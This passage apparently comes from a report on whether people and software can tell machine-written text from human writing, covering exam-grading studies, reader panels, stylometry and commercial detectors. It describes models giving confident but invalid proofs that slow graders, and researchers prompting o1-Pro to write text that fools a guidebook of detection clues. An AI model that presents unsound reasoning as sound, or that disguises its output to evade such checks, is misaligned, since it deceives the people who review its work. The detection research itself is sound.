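All of these judges knew that a machine had written some of the texts. Exam graders usually don't get this warning. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) used two take-home exams from a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich, in which students design algorithms and prove that they work. The exams had 134 and 122 student submissions. The researchers added two sets of solutions to each exam's submissions, one from GPT-4o and one from o1-preview, an early OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering. The graders learned of the experiment only after they had finished.

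Only one grader, who marked a single exercise, had been suspicious. The others said they could not tell the machine solutions from the students', even after the researchers pointed them out. The researchers had removed the habits that made the models' work easy to recognise, which were restating the problem, thinking out loud, and breaking answers up with headings and bullet points. A student could make the same edits in a few minutes, so the test was realistic, but it shows only that graders miss lightly edited machine proofs. The section on stylometry and detectors covers whether software can identify machine-written proofs.

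GPT-4o scored 46% and 56% on the two exams, just below the pass mark on both. o1-preview passed both, with 62% and 92%, and scored higher than 58% of the students on the second.

In six of the eight exercises, GPT-4o made misleading claims, which is Ding and colleagues' term for invalid arguments presented as sound reasoning. o1-preview did so in one. The graders said that these arguments took much longer to deal with than correct ones, because they had to work out exactly why a confident, well-organised argument failed. This slows oversight even when it doesn't matter whether a human or a model wrote the reasoning. Ding and colleagues suggest that penalising unjustified and misleading claims more heavily could help separate human reasoning from machine output. That seems optimistic, since students make bad arguments too and the better model made few.

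*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test at the University of Reading, in England. In the summer of 2023, the researchers submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 scripts to five psychology modules under the names of invented students. The markers also had 1,134 scripts from real students, so the GPT-4 scripts made up about 5% of the total. Some exams required four short answers and others an essay, and students took them at home, unsupervised.

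The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 essays. The undetected scripts scored just over five percentage points higher than the students' on average, and only 16% of student scripts scored higher than the typical machine script on the same module. The exception was a final-year module with only three machine scripts, which scored lower than most of the students'.

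These markers caught few of the AI-written scripts, even though ChatGPT was constantly in the news and staff had discussed it in meetings. In its guidance on misconduct, their department had told them to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material from outside the course, and citations that did not support the claims made. Some had run suspicious answers through a detector. Part of the difficulty may be that "too good to be true" also describes the work of the best students, whose marks overlapped with GPT-4's.

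Flagging a script at Reading could also lead to a misconduct case, so a marker might have suspected several scripts and reported none. Scarfe and colleagues do not report how often markers flagged real students' scripts, so we can't tell whether they flagged machine scripts more often. Even that rate would have been hard to interpret, because some of the students had probably used ChatGPT.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview are old models, and markers have had more practice since. Readers today might flag more AI-written scripts, but they might also wrongly flag more students. In *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, Andras Molnar, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, told Dolan (2026) that vigilance among university teachers can turn into paranoia. He pointed to lawsuits by students whom colleges had punished on suspicion of using AI.

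### Whether the question comes up at all

Outside universities, people may not consider that a machine could have written what they are reading. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 American adults an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written every version. One group was told that Alex had written the email unaided, another that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that it could be either. The last group was told nothing about the source, as is normal with email.

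Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. On a scale where zero is the average rating, Alex scored 0.39 as a human writer and −0.94 as someone who had used a chatbot. The group that heard it could be either gave 0.13. To estimate how much suspicion this reflects, Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader averages the two impressions, weighting each by how likely it seems. The implied probability that a machine wrote the email is then

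$$p_{AI} = \frac{I_U - I_H}{I_{AI} - I_H}$$

where $I_U$ is the average impression in the uncertain group, $I_H$ the impression of a known human writer, and $I_{AI}$ the impression of a known chatbot user. The result is about 19%. The group that had no information rated Alex at 0.43, statistically the same as a known human writer. Putting that figure into the formula gives a probability slightly below zero, which amounts to no suspicion at all.

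Ignorance of the technology does not explain this lack of suspicion, since 46 per cent of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Dolan describes a second experiment, seven months later, in which 654 adults read a social media post, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, or a dating profile. Those given no information about the source again treated the writer as human. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it.

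The uninformed group probably had not considered that AI might have written the messages. The uncertain group read the same emails, in equally imaginary situations, and a mere mention of AI lowered the ratings it gave. However, these experiments measured what people thought of the sender, and the uninformed group was not asked whether a machine might have written the message. Someone could have had a passing suspicion and rated Alex generously anyway. An employer choosing a real nanny might also read more warily than participants did in an imaginary situation.

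### From a test score to ordinary work

In a small chatbot experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood, a warning greatly improved accuracy, which is consistent with the studies of exams and emails. But none of these studies had specialists judge the same texts with and without a warning. The physicists and the Reading markers differed in much besides the warning, including the subject, the models and the penalty for a mistake, so we can't attribute the gap between 79% and 6% to the warning alone.

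Even so, there are good reasons to expect specialists to notice much less machine text in ordinary work than in a test. In a test they know to look for it, while a marker or an editor has to think of it while concentrating on something else. Tests also tend to contain many machine texts, and readers may adjust their guesses to match. Specialists also have more reason to hold back at work, because a wrong accusation can do serious harm, while a wrong guess in a test does none.

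Making readers pick one of several answers further exaggerates their skill. The Dennett experts knew that exactly one answer in five was his. They only had to pick the one that seemed most like Dennett, not decide whether an answer was suspicious enough to act on, and even a slight preference for the right answer earned full credit. The table shows how a reader with the experts' level of skill would perform on other tasks, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

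| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the human answer from five | 51% right |
| Pick the human answer from two | 77% right |
| Classify single texts, half of them human | 70% right |
| Flag single texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones | About 10% of machine texts caught |

The last row is the closest to an overseer's job, and it assumes that the reader carefully considers the origin of every text. A reader who does so for only half of the texts would catch about 5%, so the Reading markers could have been fairly skilled and still caught only 6%. They may have been reasonably good at telling GPT-4 from students but unwilling to report anyone without strong evidence, or they may hardly have thought about who wrote the answers. Their results don't show which explanation is right, and the two call for different remedies.

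Telling every marker to look for AI would help only where they had missed it through inattention, and it would also lead them to flag some human work. Suppose the Reading markers had been told to look and had matched the physicists, who caught 79% of the machine scripts and wrongly flagged 28% of the human ones. They would have caught 50 of the 63 machine scripts but, if the real students had all written their own answers, wrongly flagged about 320 of those students. A university could perhaps ask that many students to explain their answers in person, but it could hardly charge them all with misconduct.

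## People who write with AI every day, and why detection studies disagree

The most accurate reader of scientific texts was the linguistics student who had read beforehand about how models build an argument. Some editors and writers pick up similar knowledge by regularly correcting chatbot drafts at work. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether these experienced users can recognise machine-written articles, and a few were extremely good at it.

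The researchers collected 150 articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, on subjects a general reader can follow. For each article, they gave a language model the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length, and asked it to write its own version. The 300 articles averaged about 730 words. Readers judged them in five batches of 60, each with 30 human articles and 30 AI ones. They did not see the titles, so they could not easily match the two versions of a story. For each article, they chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the phrases that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. The researchers did not tell them which answers were right.

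GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch. Four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the machine articles and 51.7% of the human ones, so they were more or less guessing. Five experienced users flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and 4.0% of the human ones. (These figures come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives false positive rates of 52.5% and 3.3%, and the experienced users' individual rates also average 3.3%.) The non-users were nearly as confident as the experienced users, with an average rating of 4.0 against 4.4.

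Only the experienced users went on to the other four batches. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the second. For the third, GPT-4o reworded its own articles one sentence at a time. The fourth came from o1-Pro, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, which none of the readers had used. For the fifth, the researchers paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook. They call this "humanising" the text.

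| Machine articles | Average share caught | Average share of human articles wrongly flagged | Majority verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, reworded | 95% | 4% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-Pro, humanised | 74% | 7% | 0 of 60 |

A majority of the five readers was wrong about one article in 300, which matched the best commercial detector in the study.

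The lower averages for o1-Pro are almost entirely due to one reader, whom the paper calls Annotator 3. This reader caught 16.7% of o1-Pro's articles and none of the humanised ones, while the other four averaged 95% and 92.5% respectively. Annotator 3 had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used contractions and slang freely. Readers of moral arguments in Garcia and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they trusted answers with typing errors. Annotator 2 relied heavily on a mental list of words that ChatGPT overuses, but had trouble with Claude, missing 20% of its articles and wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones in that batch.

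### How the researchers found these readers

Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers from varied backgrounds. One, who edited machine-written text every day, judged the articles almost perfectly, and the other four became the comparison group. The researchers then recruited ten more people who frequently used language models, had edited their output and had worked as writers or editors. The recruits first judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two of the original freelancers had judged correctly. The five recruits who got at least four right then judged the rest of the first batch, and the researchers kept the four who judged at least 54 of its 60 articles correctly.

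The 92.7% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers dropped any recruit who did badly on that batch. The other four batches are a fairer test because the panel was already fixed. The five readers caught an average of 85.5% of the machine articles in those batches and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones, which is still far better than most people do.

The study provides less evidence about experienced users in general. Of the ten people recruited for their experience, only four met the researchers' standard. Experience probably did help, because five of the ten passed the five-article trial, and only about two would have passed by guessing, which succeeds about 19% of the time. But these results don't show that a teacher who uses ChatGPT every day to draft worksheets could spot a pupil's machine-written essay. Annotator 3 had used a model daily and scored 54 on the first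 batch, then failed when the model changed.

The comparison group included a writer and a copywriter, so writing for a living does not seem to be enough to make someone good at detection. It also included someone who used chatbots every day, though not for writing. People probably learn more from editing a model's prose than from asking it questions, because editors have to read every sentence and decide what is wrong with it. This is still a guess, since one group had only four people and the other had five.

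### What experienced users look for

The two groups noticed some of the same features but often drew different conclusions from them.

| Feature | People who did not write with AI | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual vocabulary | Any fancy word suggested AI | Particular overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial", suggested AI |
| Correct grammar | Suggested a person | Suggested AI, because people make more small mistakes |
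| Neutral tone | Suggested AI, which led to many false positives | A less important clue |

Experienced users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The structures they noticed included lists of exactly three items and "not only ... but also". They were suspicious of neat, hopeful conclusions and noticed when every quoted source sounded like the article itself. The models often used "notes" and "explains" where a journalist would repeat "says". One reader spotted that the models kept giving invented people the same first names, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude contained an Emily or a Sarah.

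No single word is a reliable clue that AI wrote a text. The readers' combined list of AI vocabulary includes "tapestry" and "multifaceted", but also "health", "life" and "such as", which appear in almost any magazine. When experienced users wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". Experienced users did best when they noticed many weak clues that supported the same conclusion.

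That may be why rewording did so little to fool the readers. When GPT-4o reworded its own sentences, it used the same words it tends to overuse, and the readers mentioned AI words in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 70% before. Humanising disguised the vocabulary better but left other patterns in place. For example, titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." appeared with the names of quoted people much more often in the humanised articles than in the journalists' articles. The readers were less confident about the humanised articles, and gave 15% of their answers the lowest confidence rating.

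### What a vote adds

Suppose five readers judge an article independently, each with probability $p$ of being right. The majority is right whenever three or more of them are, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Each reader is right | A majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 99% |
| 75% of the time | 90% |
| 55% of the time | 59% |
| 40% of the time | 32% |

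Voting helps good readers a great deal and near-guessers hardly at all. If readers are wrong more often than not, it makes matters worse.

The formula assumes independent errors. If five readers all distrust the word "delve", they will wrongly flag the same human articles, and their majority vote will be little more accurate than one reader's judgment. The experienced users seem to have avoided this. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates in each batch would give an expected total of about 1.3 wrong majority verdicts in 300, and the actual total was one. Russell and colleagues suggest that the panel worked well because its members looked for different things. Annotator 1 noticed names, Annotator 4 judged whether an article's details and flow made sense, and Annotator 5 paid attention to the quotations. When Annotator 3 failed completely, the other four outvoted them.

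Larger crowds can fail if everyone makes the same mistake. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by established authors and four by ChatGPT 5, and 964 readers guessed which were which. According to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, they placed about three of the eight correctly on average. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes the result as the voters' aggregate decision. If so, the crowd as a whole did slightly worse than chance. Eight stories is a very small sample, but more voters would not have corrected a shared misconception about how AI fiction reads.

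The panel's majority vote in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, but a panel with a true false positive rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. If an institution used a panel with that 2% rate and 1% of its submissions were machine-written, only about a third of the panel's flags would be correct. For a single experienced user with the group's average error rates over all five batches, about one flag in seven would be correct.

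Cost and speed also limit the method. Russell and colleagues paid $2.82 for each judgment, so a verdict from five readers came to about $14, and each reader read only eight to twelve articles an hour. A university could afford that for a disputed essay, but the researchers accept that it would not work for moderating a forum.

### What larger groups of readers achieve

Three studies published in 2026, along with a story experiment published the same year, reach very different conclusions about how well people do.

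The most favourable study is *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the upper limit of human accuracy. Its 19 annotators judged texts from 16 datasets, covering nine languages and nine subject areas, and were right 87.6% of the time. The human texts tended to be more concrete and varied, and conveyed cultural nuance better.

In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants judge 500 texts, half of them machine-written, in ten genres. After the researchers removed poor-quality responses, about 59% of the judgments were right. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". Two detectors tested on these texts were right 88% of the time.

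Short stories seem to be harder still. The preprint *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, reports that 905 adults recruited through the online platform Prolific read human-written and AI-generated stories and did no better than chance at telling them apart. The study is published in *Judgment and Decision Making*.

The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that about four in ten participants correctly identified the AI stories, which suggests these readers also leaned towards answering "human".

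*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. The study collected 2,318 judgments of news items from 1,054 people, who placed each item on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Their ratings of machine and human text did not reliably differ. The paper's conclusion that people cannot tell is too strong, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same mix, only about 46 of them concerned human text, and a group that was right 55% of the time would probably have looked no different from one that was guessing. The paper also states that everyone judged at least five items, but that would require at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice as many as it reports.

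### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from who the readers were. Russell et al. and Wang et al. both wanted to know how well people can do at best, and each found accuracy near 90% with fewer than 20 readers. The larger studies tested people who were not selected for skill. All of these results can be right if a few people are very good at detection and most perform close to chance.

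It is hard to tell in advance who those few people are. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who often used AI did no better than those who rarely used it. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the Czech survey asked about AI use of any kind, not only writing. In the story experiments, self-described experts on AI did better, but self-described experts on fiction did not.

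The readers also put in different amounts of effort. Russell and colleagues' panel spent several minutes on each article and had to justify every answer in writing. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy fell after about 30 items, as tired participants increasingly answered "fake". None of these studies separates the effect of careful reading from that of experience.

A rough calculation suggests that text length is not the main reason the studies disagree, although longer texts give readers more evidence and the Czech passages were only about 100 words long. If every extra 100 words supplies as much new evidence as the first 100, the gap between a reader's typical impressions of human and machine text, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the length. Without feedback, the Czech participants were right on 55% of pairs, which is equivalent to about 54% on single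 texts if impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Making the passages seven times longer would raise single-text accuracy to only about 60%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model's text repeats the same patterns. Russell and colleagues' comparison group read full-length articles and was right only about 52% of the time.

Kalashnikova and colleagues found that genre also matters, with participants doing better on structured and factual texts than on more complex genres. But some of this difference may come from the human texts that researchers choose. In their pilot, Russell and colleagues also used stories from a Reddit forum, where some authors wrote "u" for "you" or typed in capitals, which gave readers clues that properly edited stories would not have. The four people who did not write with AI caught 62.5% of the machine-written stories, compared with 56.7% of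 the machine-written articles.

In Milička and colleagues' study of Czech text, participants did little better than chance at spotting machine text until they received feedback. The researchers cite a study in which German speakers were less likely than Americans to mistake machine text for human writing, and they had expected a stronger effect in Czech, which models have seen less of. Wang and colleagues found 87.6% accuracy across nine languages, which shows that high accuracy is at least possible outside English.

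Detection accuracy also depends on the model and its instructions. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that accuracy varied with which model had written the text. In most of Russell and colleagues' experiments, the model received a title and a few requirements and could otherwise write in its usual style. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text and told it to continue in the same style, which probably suppressed some of its habits. Wang and colleagues found that explaining in the prompt how human and machine writing differ partly closed the gap between them in more than half of cases. Readers who are good at recognizing a model's default style may therefore do worse when someone is trying to hide the model's use.

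### Assumptions that mislead readers

Researchers had noticed that people use unreliable cues to identify AI text before the latest models appeared. Milička and colleagues describe two earlier studies. Clark and colleagues (2021) found that readers did no better than chance at telling AI-written news, recipes and stories from human ones. They also tested three kinds of brief training, and only examples with explanations helped significantly. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) found that readers of job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb profiles relied on features of the language that did not distinguish AI text from human text.

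Many readers assume that good writing comes from people, so they often mistake good AI writing for human work. The Czech participants found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to guess that the easier passage was human. In the story experiments, participants rated the AI-written stories better and more absorbing, but they also rated a story higher when told that a person had written it.

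Other readers make mistakes because they expect AI text to be polished. Milička and colleagues cite a study of student essays in which experienced teachers did slightly better than chance with good essays but could not classify weak ones, apparently because they did not expect a model to write badly on purpose. The Czech participants expected machine prose to be formal and carefully organised, like an official document. This expectation helped them when GPT-4o's passage was stiffer than the human one and misled them when it was not.

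Confident answers were less accurate. Among participants who received no feedback, answers given the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. An overseer who investigates only the cases they feel most certain about could therefore end up with a worse list of suspects than random selection would produce.

### Learning from feedback

Milička and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people could unlearn such assumptions. They randomly assigned participants to two groups, and each person judged 17 pairs of passages on varied subjects. People in one group learned after every answer whether they were right and saw which passage was which. The other group learned their results only at the end.

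Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the group without feedback did not improve. The researchers never told participants which clues to use, so the improvement came from learning. Some participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they kept applying a bad rule, but nobody who received feedback showed that pattern.

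Feedback also weakened the belief that readable writing is human. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when a participant found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, they were 3.4 times higher, so the belief still affected answers considerably.

The paper's title suggests that people can at least learn when they can't tell, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants with feedback did much better on the answers they felt surest about, and most of their mistakes no longer fell among those answers. But they were about as confident on average as the other group, and the link between their confidence and their accuracy was not statistically significant in the researchers' model. Feedback clearly reduced a harmful kind of overconfidence, but it is less certain that it taught people to recognise their own limits.

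A score of 65% on pairs is equivalent to about 61% on single texts. A teacher with that skill who judged every essay, and made both kinds of error equally often, would wrongly flag about 39% of the students who wrote their own essays. But these people had seen only 17 examples of about 100 words each. Someone who edits chatbot drafts for a living has seen far more text they know is machine-written, which may be why Russell and colleagues' panel did so well without any feedback during the study.

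Practice without correction seems to teach much less. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect too small to matter. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, but 98% of the items were machine-written, so participants could have improved simply by becoming more suspicious.

### Newer models

Russell and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Milička and colleagues trained and tested their participants only on GPT-4o. Lawrence's informal story quiz used the somewhat newer ChatGPT 5, but its readers were fantasy fiction fans who were not selected for experience with AI. All of these studies predate the models released in the autumn of 2026. Nobody has yet shown that experienced users can still detect nine in ten articles written by a current model, or that people who learn from examples of one model's writing can recognise another model's.

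Old clues to AI writing may stop working. In Russell and colleagues' study, the invented people named Emily and Sarah disappeared with o1-Pro, which more often used real people's names. Their guide to the experienced users' clues also describes AI text as avoiding dashes, and one reader took a variety of dashes and brackets as a sign of a human author. But *The Last Fingerprint* found that OpenAI's models use em dashes heavily. A reader still relying on the earlier rule would take those em dashes as evidence of a human writer.

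## Stylometry and automatic detectors: what measurement finds that readers miss

Experienced readers often look for words that stand out, such as "delve". Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, relies more on words that readers overlook. How often someone writes "the", "of" or "by" depends only slightly on the subject, and few people know how often they use these words or could control it.

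### Counting common words

Stylometry's best-known early success concerns *The Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 supporting the proposed US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) describes how the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tackled the question in 1963 by counting 70 function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which have little meaning of their own. They compared the disputed essays with essays each man was known to have written, and the counts pointed to Madison for all twelve. One of the most useful words was "upon", which Hamilton used often and Madison hardly ever.

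In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, Burrows's Delta, which remains one of the most widely used. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) set out the calculation in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*. The analyst picks the $n$ most common words in a collection of texts and works out what share $p$ of each text every word makes up. The next step is to standardise these shares:

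$$z = \frac{p - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the word's average share across the collection and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Without this step, "the" would swamp everything else, simply because it is so common. Dividing by $\sigma$ also gives more weight to a difference in a word that most writers use at about the same rate. Delta is the average absolute difference between two texts' standardised scores:

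$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i^{(1)} - z_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose we compare a text with two references, one built from human writing and one from a model's, using only three words.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | |
| Human reference | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | |
| Model reference | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.8 | |
| Difference from human reference | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
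| Difference from model reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The text is much closer to the model. Because Delta is a plain average, we can see how much each word contributes. Words 1 and 3 account for six sevenths of the distance from the human reference. Real analyses use hundreds of words, but an examiner can still break down the result this way and show an accused writer which words produced it, which most detectors don't allow.

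### From "which author?" to "human or machine?"

Mosteller and Wallace had only two candidates, both of whom had left plenty of similar writing, and they could assume that one of them had written each essay. Delta also depends on the true author being among the candidates, because some reference is always the closest, even if its author did not write the text.

The human reference in the example is an average over many people, not one author's style, and individuals can be far from it. A lawyer whose scores for the three words are 0.9, 0.6 and −0.7 would be 1.07 from the human reference and 0.10 from the model, so the same method would classify her writing as machine-generated. One person's habits also vary with the kind of text. Suddaby and Ross left out Percy Shelley's essays because they differed so much from his novels that including them made attribution less accurate. A model's style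 also varies with its version and instructions.

Researchers therefore usually collect many human and machine texts of the same kind and train a classifier to tell them apart. For *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) took 100 comments on Japanese government policy written by members of the public and had seven AI systems, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, write 50 each. They counted function words, pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, and grammatical patterns within phrases. A classifier labelled each text after training on the other 449. It identified all 350 machine comments and wrongly flagged one human comment.

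The researchers also showed eight of these texts, one human and one from each system, to 403 Japanese adults. Participants judged the machine comments to be AI-written 44% of the time and the human comment 48% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart on these texts. They did worst with o1's comment, which 59% took for human, while only 45% recognised the human comment as human. Yet o1's comments were no closer to human writing than GPT-4o's on all three measures combined. A text can apparently seem more human to readers without matching human habits more closely, although with only one comment per system, o1's may just have been unusually convincing.

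The readers lacked the classifier's training on hundreds of labelled examples in the same genre. Milička and colleagues' Czech participants improved noticeably after feedback on only a few passages. The classifier's task was also easy, since the systems were given only a title and a role, such as "business person". In earlier work by the same group, accuracy fell to about 90% when ChatGPT had a human example to follow.

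### A footprint from writing but not from editing

The Japanese result doesn't show whether the same habits distinguish model-written text in other genres. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) looked for such habits by measuring 14 features of about 45,000 English texts written by people and eight openly available models, including encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and Reddit stories. A simple classifier using only these features was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

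Lexical diversity and entropy helped distinguish machine texts from human ones across almost all genres and models. Machine texts repeated words less (higher lexical diversity) and used their vocabulary more evenly (higher entropy). The usefulness of most other features, such as punctuation and sentence length, depended heavily on the genre and the model. This may be why a reader's rule of thumb works well on one set of texts and badly on another.

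Some models were much harder to distinguish from humans. When Shan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, accuracy was between 92% and 99% for seven of the eight but only 79% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Accuracy was 82% and 79% for two newer commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. If a classifier with 79% accuracy is equally accurate on humans and models, it wrongly flags about one human in five, which is too many to use it as grounds for accusing anyone.

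Shan and colleagues then had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts in many ways, producing more than 270,000 versions. Editing barely raised lexical diversity and slightly lowered entropy. It mainly reduced the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, a measure that had been poor at identifying fully machine-written text. Editing therefore leaves different traces from generation, and a tool that relies on the traces of generation will tend to miss edited text. The 14 features separated edited from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, but edited from human text with only 0.80. EditLens, the technology behind version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector, was weaker on the first comparison (0.85) and stronger on the second (0.97). An overseer who permits editing but not generation could benefit from using both.

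### How detectors work

Most detectors rely on one of two ideas. The older one is that a machine's words are easier for another machine to predict. The detector runs a language model over the text and records the probability $p$ that the model gives to each token in turn. The usual summary is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

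Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one in four, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of one in fifty. The detector flags text with low perplexity. Low perplexity is compatible with the high lexical diversity that Shan and colleagues found, because a text can use many different words and still use each where a model gives it a high probability.

Raw perplexity is a crude measure, since some subjects are more predictable than others no matter who writes about them. Newer methods try to correct for this. Binoculars, for example, uses two language models and compares how surprising the text is with how surprising one model's predictions are to the other.

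The second approach is to train a classifier on texts labelled "human" or "machine", without specifying which features to use. Pangram and an older open detector built on the RoBERTa model both work this way. Such a classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure, but some of them may be accidents of its training examples. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of one detector on student essays. The version trained on essays had an AUROC of 0.81, while the one trained on scientific papers scored 0.33, so it tended to rank human essays as more machine-like than the machine ones. All its researchers work for Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection. *Spotlights and Blindspots*, by Stowe and Patil, also at Pindrop, compared 15 detection models and found that none excelled everywhere.

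### How often they are wrong

Jabarian and Imas (2025), economists who declare no conflict of interest, tested three commercial detectors and the open RoBERTa detector in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Their 1,992 passages included news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, with machine versions by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed machine text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did reasonably well but were unsuitable for passages under 50 words. The RoBERTa detector did far worse, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian, reports that it wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text.

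Jabarian and Imas also propose that an institution should first decide what rate of false accusations it will tolerate, then set each detector's cut-off to stay below that limit and compare how much machine text each one catches. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught machine text reliably. But a sample of 1,992 passages is too small to establish very low error rates. Even if all of them had been human and a detector had flagged none, its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays a year would falsely accuse about 150 students.

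Pangram's own figures are much lower than that. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% and says that the detector misses 0.34% of machine text. Its co-authors include Jenna Russell, who led the earlier study of experienced users, in which Pangram was the best commercial detector. The report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, but the two error rates together imply at least 0.9965, so the three figures can't all describe the same set of texts.

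Outside evidence also points to a low false positive rate for ordinary English. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled pre-ChatGPT essays "AI". But both detectors also have a "mixed" label, and counting it as AI use raised Pangram's false positive rate considerably. Counting "mixed" labels and also accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. Two admissions offices using the same software could therefore wrongly suspect very different numbers of applicants, depending on which labels and confidence levels they count as AI use.

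Desai and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models now match the specialised detectors. Detectors and models both change quickly, so published scores soon go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, fixed the detector versions in its own test as of June 2026 because companies can update their detectors without notice.

These low error rates do not hold in every language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested publicly downloadable detectors on Kazakh text, and one flagged 81% of human passages as machine-generated. That detector gave human text higher scores than machine text, so changing its cut-off would not have helped. Detectors based on predictability kept false positives near 1% once the researchers set the cut-off using Kazakh text, but missed much of the machine text.

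*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged between 9% and 15% of abstracts published from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows how many of those flags were mistakes, because some researchers certainly used ChatGPT in those years. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) concludes that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some definitions of AI text, particularly definitions based on something other than whether a model generated the words.

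### Machine-written proofs

Mathematics looks like a hard case for all of these methods. A proof can be worded in fewer ways than a restaurant review, and much of it consists of symbols. The graders at ETH Zurich who marked proofs by GPT-4o and o1-preview could not tell them from students' work. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested whether software could do better, using research papers instead of exams.

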